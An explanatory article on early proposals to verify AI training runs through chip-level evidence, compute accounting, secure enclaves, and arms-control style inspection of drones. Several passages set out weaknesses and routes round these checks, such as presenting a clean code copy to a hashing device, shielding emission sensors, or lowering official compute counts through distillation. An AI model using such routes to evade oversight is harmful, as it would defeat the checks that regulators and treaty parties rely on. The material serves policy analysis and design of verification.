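# Early proposals to monitor and verify AI training through hardware, 2020–2023

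## What a training run is and what it means to verify one

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers, campaigners and artificial intelligence (AI) companies published proposals for checking how developers train large AI models. Most of the proposals relied on evidence from the computer chips that carry out the training. Some would have had the chips log their own activity. Others would have set up registers of chip owners or placed inspectors inside data centres.

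The proposals repeatedly considered two situations: a government wants companies on its territory to follow a rule, or several states have agreed on a limit and don't want to take each other's word for it. Nuclear arms control had dealt with the second problem for more than fifty years, and many of the proposals borrowed from it openly. In October 2023, part of this thinking entered US policy when a presidential order required companies to report their largest training runs.

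### How developers train a large model

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. In rough outline, the chips training a language model pass a batch of text through the network to produce predictions of each next word. The training program measures how wrong the predictions were, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. Then it takes the next batch. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times, and the final weights are the model. They fit in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

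The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the developer splits the weights across the memory of many. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. These processors are called AI chips, and NVIDIA's H100 is the best-known example from the period. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so the links between them matter as well as the speed of each chip. NVIDIA lists a connection of 900 gigabytes per second for the H100. Gaming cards have slower links, which makes them a poor substitute in the biggest runs. This was politically convenient for Shavit's proposal, since a rule about data-centre chips could leave home computers alone.

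Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) guess that a single copy needs a few dozen chips. Copies can run in many places that no regulator knows about, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. This explains the interest in training, which for a large model requires a big and expensive installation. But at most times most AI chips are answering users, because so many people use AI models. Amazon's cloud division said this made up 90% of its AI workload. A hall full of AI chips is therefore weak evidence of a training run.

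### Counting compute

"Compute", the field's word for computing power, can mean either the total number of operations used to train a model or the number of operations a chip or data centre can perform each second. The first is like distance and the second like speed. The usual unit for the total is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation.

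Shavit takes an H100 to perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, that is, numbers that each occupy sixteen binary digits. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a day performs

10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so the same training would take one chip roughly 3,600 days, or ten years, and a thousand chips less than four days. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about eight times as many operations. These times assume that no chip ever waits for another, so real runs last longer.

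The count also depends on how an operation is defined. NVIDIA rates the H100 at twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to the shorter format can reach a higher count in the same time on the same machines. Sastry and colleagues refer to "operations" in general for this reason, and they note that methods of measuring training compute were not yet fully standardised.

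People paid attention to training compute because it correlated with what models could do. Researchers had found that a model's error falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and weights, a pattern described by scaling laws. Developers acted on these findings. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of about 350 million over thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Compute remains a rough proxy for ability, because a better algorithm can achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Models that would once have exceeded a fixed compute limit can then fall below it.

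### Why chips looked easier to watch than data or algorithms

A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for concentrating on compute. Their paper appeared in February 2024, but Shavit had cited it as concurrent work in March 2023, and most of the earlier proposals use the same reasoning.

Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to contain once it is released. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Computing capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to others, and whoever physically holds the chips can disconnect everyone else. Inspectors can also count chips and look up what each can do, but they can't measure a research team's talent this way.

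Large clusters of chips are also conspicuous. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sites of this kind can cost several billion dollars, cover the area of several football fields and need permits and a power allocation. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023.

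A few firms dominated the AI chip supply chain, so a government that wanted to know where new chips went would have had few firms to ask. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues think this would be costly. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, so a satellite picture of one does little to show whether it is used for AI. The harder problem is that even when inspectors know a site is used for AI, they cannot tell from the outside what its owner is training. Shavit points out that a model meant for public benefit and a model meant for crime need the same hardware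 and differ at most in code and data. This led him and others to turn from watching buildings to collecting evidence on the chips themselves.

The approach also assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing very large numbers of specialised chips, and Shavit says that researchers disagree about this. He also concedes that smaller models can do serious harm, and that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, similarly considers only training on industrial quantities of specialised chips, because it looked relatively tractable to verify and was growing in importance.

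### Monitoring and verification

It helps to distinguish monitoring from verification, though writers often run the two terms together and Baker shortens the pair to "M&V". Monitoring means collecting information. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote with the London centre VERTIC, treats it as the part of verification that supplies the facts, through instruments or human inspectors, on site or from a distance.

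*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the UN definition of verification, which covers both "the collection, collation and analysis of information" and the resulting judgement of "whether a party is complying with its obligations". The wording comes from a panel of government experts whose report was published by the United Nations (2007). Verification in arms control examines a party's conduct, and Mittelsteadt warns that in computing the word usually means analysing whether software behaves as expected.

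So verification requires an obligation. A statistics office that asks every company how many AI chips it owns is monitoring, even if it has no rule in mind. Baker imagines an agreement among a few countries under which any training run with certain high-risk characteristics needs advance approval from an independent safety auditor. Under that agreement, the chip count would become evidence for deciding whether a company had started such a run without approval.

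Arms controllers have never required verification to provide certainty. In UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010), Ola Dahlman, a specialist in nuclear test bans, recalls the standard that the American negotiator Paul Nitze gave the US Senate for a 1988 missile treaty: verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Minor cheating may go undetected under this standard. Dahlman also distinguishes checking that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete. The first is fairly straightforward, since an inspector can visit a declared data centre and count what is there. The second is much harder, because it means establishing that no undeclared data centre exists, and visiting the declared one does little to show that.

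Shavit takes the terms Prover and Verifier from cryptography. The Prover develops the AI system and wants to show that it has followed the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it has. The Prover may be a company facing its national regulator, or a state facing a rival state or an international body. Shavit assumes that the Prover would gladly break the rules, but only if it could still appear compliant. He therefore treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

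The Verifier needs enough information to reach a judgement, but the Prover has reason to keep its weights, data and training settings secret because they are often the most valuable things it owns.

### Five tools from computer security

Most of the technical proposals try to get around this conflict with existing computer security tools. Chipmakers had already built versions of these tools into commercial products.

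A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest edit gives a completely different one, and it is practically impossible to recover the file from its hash. Mittelsteadt ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got 64 characters.

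A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Apple's devices use signatures to make sure they run only approved programs.

Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip and controls the hardware. The chip's owner seldom changes it, and the manufacturer can design the chip to reject any version without the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA used this kind of mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

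Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device about the software it is running. An inspector in one country could request such a statement from a chip in another, receive the hash of the chip's firmware, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Shavit acknowledges that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat this method.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Many phones keep the owner's fingerprint data in one. A banking app receives the result of a fingerprint check but not the fingerprint itself.

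### Nine cases, 2020–2023

- **April 2020:** A large group of researchers publishes a report on verifiable claims about AI, with recommendations on secure hardware and compute accounting.
- **February 2021:** Mittelsteadt's brief for CSET proposes ways to inspect weapons such as military drones for AI.
- **March 2021:** Hengrui Jia and colleagues present proof-of-learning, a way to check a training record by rerunning part of it.
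- **By 2022:** Chipmakers are selling processors with signed firmware, attestation and enclaves.
- **March 2023:** Shavit publishes a design for monitoring large training runs through logs on the chips.
- **April 2023:** Baker publishes his study of verification in nuclear arms control and its lessons for AI treaties.
- **Spring 2023:** Campaigners and AI companies publicly call for chip tracking and an international inspectorate.
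- **July to October 2023:** Policy researchers propose registries of large models, identity checks on cloud customers and a registry of AI chips.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets reporting thresholds for large training runs and computing clusters.

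## The 2020 report on verifiable claims: secure hardware and compute accounting

In April 2020, almost sixty researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a report on how AI developers could back up what they say about their own work. The lead authors came mainly from OpenAI and research centres at the University of Cambridge. Another author, Girish Sastry, was later first author of the 2024 paper on computing power.

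*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. It draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers are willing to board because of laws, institutions and engineering norms, and a manufacturer's publicity about safety would not be enough.

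The report proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be shown false and for which people can produce evidence and arguments. A company's promise to follow its own published rules on data use comes fairly close to this, unlike a promise to act in society's interest. Brundage and colleagues admit that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones the public cares about most. In arms control a treaty sets the obligation, whereas here the developer writes its own. The claims are also meant for rival developers, because a company that can't tell whether its competitors are being careful has a reason to be less careful itself.

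"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes ten mechanisms. Four concern institutions: outside auditors, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for people who report bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of information about accidents. Three concern software: audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system, research into why models give the answers they do, and tools for training on private data without exposing it. The last three concern hardware: security features on AI chips, a detailed count of the compute used by a single project, and public money for academics to obtain computing power, so that people with no financial stake can test companies' claims.

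### Enclaves for AI chips

By 2020 many phones and ordinary server processors had secure enclaves, but chips built specially for machine learning, such as Google's TPU, did not. Developers were moving their largest training runs to these chips.

Brundage and colleagues expected that adding security features to AI chips would be expensive. A chipmaker has to fit the features into each new design and recover the cost from sales of that design. If the work costs $10 million, it adds $10 per chip when a million are sold, but $1,000 per chip when ten thousand are sold. AI chips were replaced quickly and made in small batches, and many of the firms that designed them were much smaller than Intel or NVIDIA. Brundage and colleagues also doubted that an enclave was always the right form, because AI chips use their surface differently and their makers may worry about different attacks. They asked industry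 and universities to develop security features for AI chips together. Failing that, they wanted agreed methods for handing the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected chip without losing the protection.

The feature Brundage and colleagues found most promising was a guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip. One could build it with a chip that decrypts the weights only internally and runs firmware with no command for exporting them. The chip would use remote attestation to prove to an outsider that it runs this firmware. Anyone who has a file of weights can copy it, so such a guarantee would make theft much harder and allow a regulator to know where each copy of a model is. But the largest models do not fit on one chip, so the guarantee would have to cover a group of chips and the links between them. The report mentions the idea in a single sentence, as a building block for later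 policies, and does not include a design.

To show how much enclaves reduce performance, the report cites an experiment from *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018). The paper describes Myelin, a system for organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. In the standard example, several clinics hold patient records. Each clinic encrypts its records and uses remote attestation to check which program the enclave is running before letting the enclave read them. The researchers tested Myelin by training ResNet-32, a small image classifier, on 50,000 tiny pictures using an Intel server processor.

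| Training set-up | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, no protection | 12.3 | 92.4% |
| Enclave, with privacy noise | 12.9 | 90.8% |
| Enclave, without privacy noise | 11.4 | 92.4% |

Brundage and colleagues quote only the first two rows, which make it look as if the enclave lengthened training by about 5% and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. The third row shows that the lost accuracy came not from the enclave but from differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to each update of the weights so that the finished model reveals little about any one patient. A Verifier who only wants to know which training program ran doesn't need the noise. The enclave also added so little time that the enclave run without noise was faster than the unprotected one.

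This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about large training runs. The experiment compared an ordinary processor with the same processor in protected mode. It did not measure the far greater loss from giving up specialised chips, which a developer in 2020 would have had to do to use an enclave. It also used a single machine, while a large run has to protect the traffic between hundreds or thousands of chips.

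The set-up also assumed an attacker who controls everything in the computer except the inside of the processor, and it required everyone to trust Intel, which issues the keys. But a developer being checked by a government may own both the processor and the building that houses it. Brundage and colleagues knew that researchers had broken some enclaves, and they claimed only that doing so would take fairly extreme measures. Within a few years, chipmakers were selling the missing hardware, AI chips with enclaves.

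### Counting the compute of one project

The report's second hardware proposal is "high-precision compute measurement". Researchers often reported their compute use in papers, and data centres had tools to log what their own machines did. But there was no common method, so nobody could reliably compare one developer's figure with another's.

Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why training compute is hard to report consistently. Developers mix number formats within one run, for example 8-bit for some steps and 32-bit for others, and use different types of chip for parts of the same project. Many also start from an already trained model. If a lab adds 1% more training to such a model, it can honestly report either the 1% or the whole. Industry groups had begun to standardise measurements for running finished models, but had made less progress on training.

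As a remedy, the report proposed a pilot in which one or more labs would account for as much of a single project's compute as they could. They would do this more precisely than anyone had before, with help from researchers who study computer performance, and then say whether other labs could do the same.

Better counts would be useful to an outside auditor. In the example that Brundage and colleagues give, an auditor notices that an organisation has more computing power than it reportedly used on the project under audit, and so discovers activities that it did not report. They attach no numbers to this, but some invented ones show what the auditor would be up against. Take a lab with a thousand chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. Over ninety days the most they could perform is

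1,000 × 8.64 × 10^19 × 90 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 operations.

The lab reports a project of 3 × 10^24 operations, which leaves more than half the capacity unexplained. Idle time could account for the gap, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak speed, the thousand chips would have performed about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, close to the lab's figure. At 50%, they would have performed 3.9 × 10^24. The difference is about two and a half times the compute that trained GPT-3, so an auditor who has to guess how busy the chips were could miss an entire model of that size. The method needs logs of what the chips did, and it needs to cover chips that the lab rents elsewhere.

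Brundage and colleagues did not want to make any of this compulsory. They wrote that they "do not advocate for requiring uniformly comprehensive compute reporting", because the accounting costs money and nobody had agreed what would count as success. They also thought that only experts might understand the results, or that the method might work only for projects with a simple training process. They were unsure who should see the reports, since companies have trade secrets and government labs have security concerns, and suggested that auditors might help. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement of the report, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, described all ten mechanisms as voluntary.

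A voluntary scheme is weak because a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. The report largely accepts this, noting that checkable evidence may still go unchecked, that people who are harmed may lack the power to act on it, and that regulation will be needed to make developers provide evidence on important claims. In its announcement, *Improving verifiability*, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms in the future, without committing to any particular one.

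### Cloud providers and countable chips

Two shorter passages are closer to the proposals of 2023. One concerns cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Even large AI labs relied on them for some or all of their work, and one provider serves many customers, so a few firms could affect a large part of the field. Providers already had rules on acceptable use and checked who their customers were, a practice known by the banking term "Know Your Customer". Brundage and colleagues suggest extending both to the misuse of AI and propose a forum where providers could compare notes on detecting it. They don't specify what providers should ask or which customers they should question. Researchers took up those issues in detail in 2023.

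The other passage is in an appendix on arms control, written mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. No higher authority enforces arms treaties, so each signatory has to be able to see whether the others comply. It is hard to say exactly what an AI treaty should prohibit because AI is widely available and has civilian as well as military uses.

In a couple of paragraphs, the appendix describes hardware as "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because inspectors can count and track chips but not code or data. Sastry and colleagues gave the same reason at length four years later. Export controls and on-site inspections, which states already use for other goods, might therefore work for chips. According to a footnote, the idea is exploratory and would face major practical challenges.

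### How developers count compute now

The EU has since written a counting method of the kind missing in 2020. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, if training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission (2025) explains how to count these operations in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025.

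Developers may use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two common ones. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. The Commission's example is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's A100. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and an assumed U of 50%, that gives

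200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 operations.

Every value here except U is easy to look up. If the chips had achieved 35%, the true figure would be 30% lower, and this guess alone would use up the whole margin of error.

The other method needs no information about the chips. For large language models of the usual kind,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counted again each time the developer reuses them. The factor of 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, so 2 + 4 = 6. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

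The annex settles most of the difficulties that Brundage and colleagues had listed. Operations count equally in any number format. Developers who use several types of chip take a weighted average of the chips' peak speeds. A developer who builds on an existing model's weights must add the compute used to train that model. The compute used to generate synthetic training text also counts, unless the text is publicly accessible, and this includes rejected samples, so a developer who generates a hundred samples and keeps ten counts the compute for all hundred.

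Some of these rules favour simplicity over accuracy. Because all formats count equally, a developer can still raise its count by switching to shorter numbers. The Commission also leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of "reward models", which score another model's answers while it learns. This is reasonable if the aim is to estimate what went into one model, but the official count can then be far below the total computation done on the developer's chips. The auditor imagined in the 2020 report, comparing a lab's capacity with its reported compute, could therefore find a large gap even if the lab had followed the rules.

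Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, raises a different problem in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. It estimates that when the EU drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. Developers now depend much more on later training and on distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model towards the smaller one's total, so a distilled model can have a low official count even though its abilities took a great deal of compute to produce.

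The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has also published an issue brief, *Measuring Training Compute*, that recommends principles for measuring and reporting compute. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on what models can do, but treats compute as a useful stand-in until better tests mature. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, still finds a need for standardised methods, partly because training compute is hard to estimate for models with complex designs.

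Compute reporting is no longer purely voluntary in the EU. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can request information, and the guidelines set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it could impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where such rules don't apply, reporting is still patchy. *Estimation*, the notes to Epoch AI's database of models, explains that Epoch's staff often have to work out training compute themselves because developers don't state it plainly.

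*FLOP Around and Find Out*, a forum post on measuring training runs from the outside, points out that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and in California's law SB 53 rest entirely on figures that developers report themselves. Rival states could not rely on each other's self-reports, so a treaty between them would need a technical way to estimate how many operations a training run had used.

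## The 2021 CSET brief on inspecting weapons for AI

States may also want to limit what AI does inside a weapon, regardless of who trained it or how much compute they used. Campaigners had called for such limits for years, often as a rule that a human must decide whether a weapon fires. Mittelsteadt thought the discussion had stalled partly because nobody had practical ways to check compliance. In his February 2021 brief, he considers how an inspector could tell whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and, if so, what that AI can command, but not how the AI was trained.

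AI leaves no visible mark on the machine that runs it, and machine learning produces software that even skilled engineers can't read. States also keep their military software secret, and few would agree to show an inspector all of the drone's software. Many experts had argued that an inspector would need to see all of it, because AI hidden in any unexamined part could be controlling the weapon.

### Opening part of the machine

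Mittelsteadt gets around this by treating a drone as a collection of subsystems. Sensors, navigation, communications, targeting and firing each have their own software, and an operating system coordinates them. He compares the drone to an iPhone, which contains an AI, Siri, alongside many ordinary programs. Apple would be far more willing to show an inspector the code of the flashlight app than the whole operating system.

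A treaty could divide each weapon into two kinds of zone. In a "verification zone", inspectors may examine the code and hardware. A "quarantine zone" stays closed to them, and its owner can keep the operating system and other secrets there. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, so they only have to find out whether a command can travel from a quarantine zone into a verification zone.

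The simplest way to prevent this is an air gap, with no physical connection between the two. Where the subsystems have to communicate, the designers can add a checkpoint, which is software that checks every instruction entering the open zone and accepts only those from approved senders. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand, unlike the AI's code. Mittelsteadt also describes "centaur checkpoints", which let some instructions from a closed zone through. For example, a navigation AI might be allowed to send target coordinates but not the order to fire.

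His main example is a drone that must not use force without a human decision. The parties agree that the weapon-release subsystem is a verification zone and that the fuel system, which has nothing to do with the rule, is a quarantine zone. The inspector checks the weapon-release subsystem for AI and then traces every instruction it can receive back to its source. If an instruction can come from a quarantine zone, an AI might be sending it, and the inspector can't certify the drone. If all instructions come from zones that are open to inspection and contain no AI, such as a link to a human operator, the drone passes. A drone that fails may still comply with the rule, since the quarantine zone may contain no AI.

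The inspection establishes where the order to fire comes from, but not how much thought the human gave it. A drone with a centaur checkpoint would still pass if an AI chose the target and a tired operator approved every suggestion. Maas (2019) raises a related doubt in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, arguing that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary workings of a complex system, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

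Mittelsteadt admits that existing weapons would be hard to inspect in this way. Their subsystems are often too interconnected to separate, and a checkpoint could slow the weapon down. Opening part of a weapon to foreign inspectors also makes the weapon easier to hack. He expects militaries to make the changes gradually as they build new systems, and to keep their best technology out of the open zones.

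### Searching for AI chips

If a state refuses to show any software, inspectors could look for AI chips instead. This reveals less than inspecting software, because nobody can read a chip's design with the naked eye. Inspectors would look for chips that run a finished model, since the training took place elsewhere. If the weapon-release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it.

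Mittelsteadt expected this search to become more reliable. He cited a January 2019 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one kind of task.

Graphics processors, which are not ASICs, were still the main type of AI chip in data centres in 2023, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the forecast looks wrong there. But Mittelsteadt counts graphics processors as AI chips too, and an inspector could recognise an H100 as easily as an ASIC. His broader expectation, that specialised hardware would be a sign of AI, held up well for large installations.

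It is much less convincing for weapons. Mittelsteadt gives no separate figure for them, and he concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly. They may be enough for a small drone. He replies that a military spending millions on an autonomous system will want the fastest chips, and that a system too slow to be dangerous needn't worry regulators. This argument holds for large drones and vehicles, but cheap weapons can be dangerous in large numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth use swarms of small anti-personnel drones as an example of a weapon states might want to limit.

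The spread of AI chips would make the search less informative in another way. If treaties allow drones to navigate by AI, most drones will carry an AI chip, and finding one won't show whether AI controls the weapon. The inspector would then have to trace the wiring, as in the zone inspection. Mittelsteadt calls the chip search blunt and recommends it as a first pass.

### After the inspectors leave

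Mittelsteadt adopts Paul Nitze's standard that inspectors must catch a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. He adds that a method falling short of this can still reduce harm if it leaves potential cheats unsure they would escape detection.

Nitze's standard is harder to meet for software than for missiles. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article adapted from their earlier report, Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build another missile. For example, a fleet of drones could pass an inspection in the morning and have different firing software by the evening. Yearly visits would be useless against this, so Mittelsteadt suggests several ways to keep checking between visits.

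One method is to hash the code. After inspecting a verification zone, the inspector computes and keeps a hash of its software. On the next visit the inspector computes the hash again, and if the two differ, somebody has changed the code. The inspector never has to keep a copy of the code. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device fitted to the drone that computes the hash from time to time and broadcasts it.

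The brief discusses one weakness, that someone might break the hash function and find altered code with the same hash. It describes this as immensely improbable, since Bitcoin relies on such functions and hackers with a great deal to gain have failed to break them. It seems easier to cheat by giving the device a clean copy of the approved code while the drone runs something else. Preventing this, as remote attestation is meant to do, would take hardware that the drone's owner can't tamper with.

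A changed hash also doesn't show what changed, so a repaired bug looks the same as a new AI that can fire the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre describe a scenario in which a state improves its software on the eve of a conflict, the monitoring devices raise an alarm, and its rivals conclude that it is cheating. As an alternative, they mention fixing the approved code in hardware, for example in memory that nobody can rewrite.

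Mittelsteadt also considers obfuscation, a way of scrambling code so that it still runs but people can't read it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the drone's code later. He notes that, according to DARPA, the US military's research agency, the best techniques took only about a day's work to crack.

His last tool needs no access to the code. Electronic devices emit electromagnetic radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, as they process instructions, and spies have long known how to learn from it. The signals from a drone are too garbled to identify the programs it is running. Mittelsteadt considers this an advantage, because a sensor could detect a change in the software without revealing what the software does. The sensor would first record the patterns that the approved software produces. If it later detected an unfamiliar pattern, it would alert the inspectors,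 who would return to investigate.

As evidence, Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. He infers that inspectors could detect cheating "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". This is too optimistic, because the figure doesn't include the rate of false alarms. Suppose a sensor checks the drone once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks. That makes 1,440 / 1,000 ≈ 1.4 false alarms a day per drone, or about 700 for a fleet of 500. These numbers are invented, but Mittelsteadt lists several things that could cause false alarms, including ageing chips, power lines and radar jamming.

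He also says that researchers still need to study how well the method works on machine learning systems. Retraining would probably be hard to detect, because a retrained neural network of the same size performs the same sequence of calculations with different weights. Its emissions might hardly change, even if it now picks different targets. The owner of the drone could also shield the sensor, which an outsider planting malicious software usually can't do.

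### Whether a limit on military AI needs checking

Scharre and Lamberth argue in the CNAS report that arms control succeeds when states both want it and can make it work. They note that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have mostly given up chemical weapons because they are less useful in war. Many militaries regard AI as "game-changing", which makes them reluctant to limit it.

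Limits are more workable when they are clear as well as verifiable. A rule of "no AI" would be much less clear than the old rule of "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for tasks as harmless as scheduling repairs. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states promising "no industrialization". Mittelsteadt's scheme partly avoids this problem because it protects particular functions, such as firing, but the parties would still have to agree which subsystems carry out the decision to fire.

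Scharre and Lamberth call inspections a "weak solution" as long as states can change their software so easily. They suggest regulating things that outsiders can see and that are hard to change. For instance, states could ban all small armed drones, not only those with AI. Some Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Such broad limits also make states give up weapons that nobody objected to. States could also regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships. Regulating behaviour wouldn't help with AI in nuclear command systems, which rivals can't observe.

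Mittelsteadt thinks that AI arms control may stall without practical ways to verify compliance. History gives some reason to doubt this. The 1925 protocol against poison gas had no formal verification, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation did more than law to restrain states in wartime. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. However, its researchers consider such agreements fragile because nothing slows their collapse when trust declines, and they describe a thirty-year decline in verified agreements.

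Maas draws on other parts of the nuclear record to argue that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. Neither requires inspecting the inside of a drone, although experts would have to design any inspection. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), draws similar lessons for AI safety but acknowledges that other experts consider nuclear parallels an irrelevant distraction.

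### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a UN body own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself, while countries ran peaceful power plants under licence. The group assumed that inspections would not be enough.

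Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN negotiations, made the plan tougher. His version, presented that June, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies. He said the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all bombs be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

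Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Monitoring strict enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Mittelsteadt's zones are meant to reduce this conflict between transparency and security. They might work better between two states that both have armed drones, because each could open the same subsystem at the same time. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, so any order of steps would have favoured one side.

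Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. A state can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without the other's consent, and the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control without much disruption to industry. Private companies also develop most AI, and new developers face lower barriers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* nevertheless returns to the idea of an international owner, arguing that an "International Monopoly" is worth considering because the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

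### From the weapon to the data centre

In October 2022 Scharre and Lamberth wrote only that states "could conceivably" try to limit large-scale compute, and they were unsure how long developers would keep spending so much on it. By 2023, after the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and OpenAI had released GPT-4, they considered computing hardware an especially valuable point of control. Lamberth and Scharre regarded models like GPT-4 as having both civilian and military uses from the start. A model that can help someone plan a cyberattack is dangerous even if nobody installs it in a weapon, so an inspector who examines only weapons will miss it.

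Mittelsteadt's inspector searches weapons for the chips that run a model, and a single ordinary processor might be enough to break the rules. An inspector at a data centre would look for the thousands of specialised chips that a large training run needs, so missing a few would hardly matter. Lamberth and Scharre therefore think that controls on compute could work even if some chips escape them.

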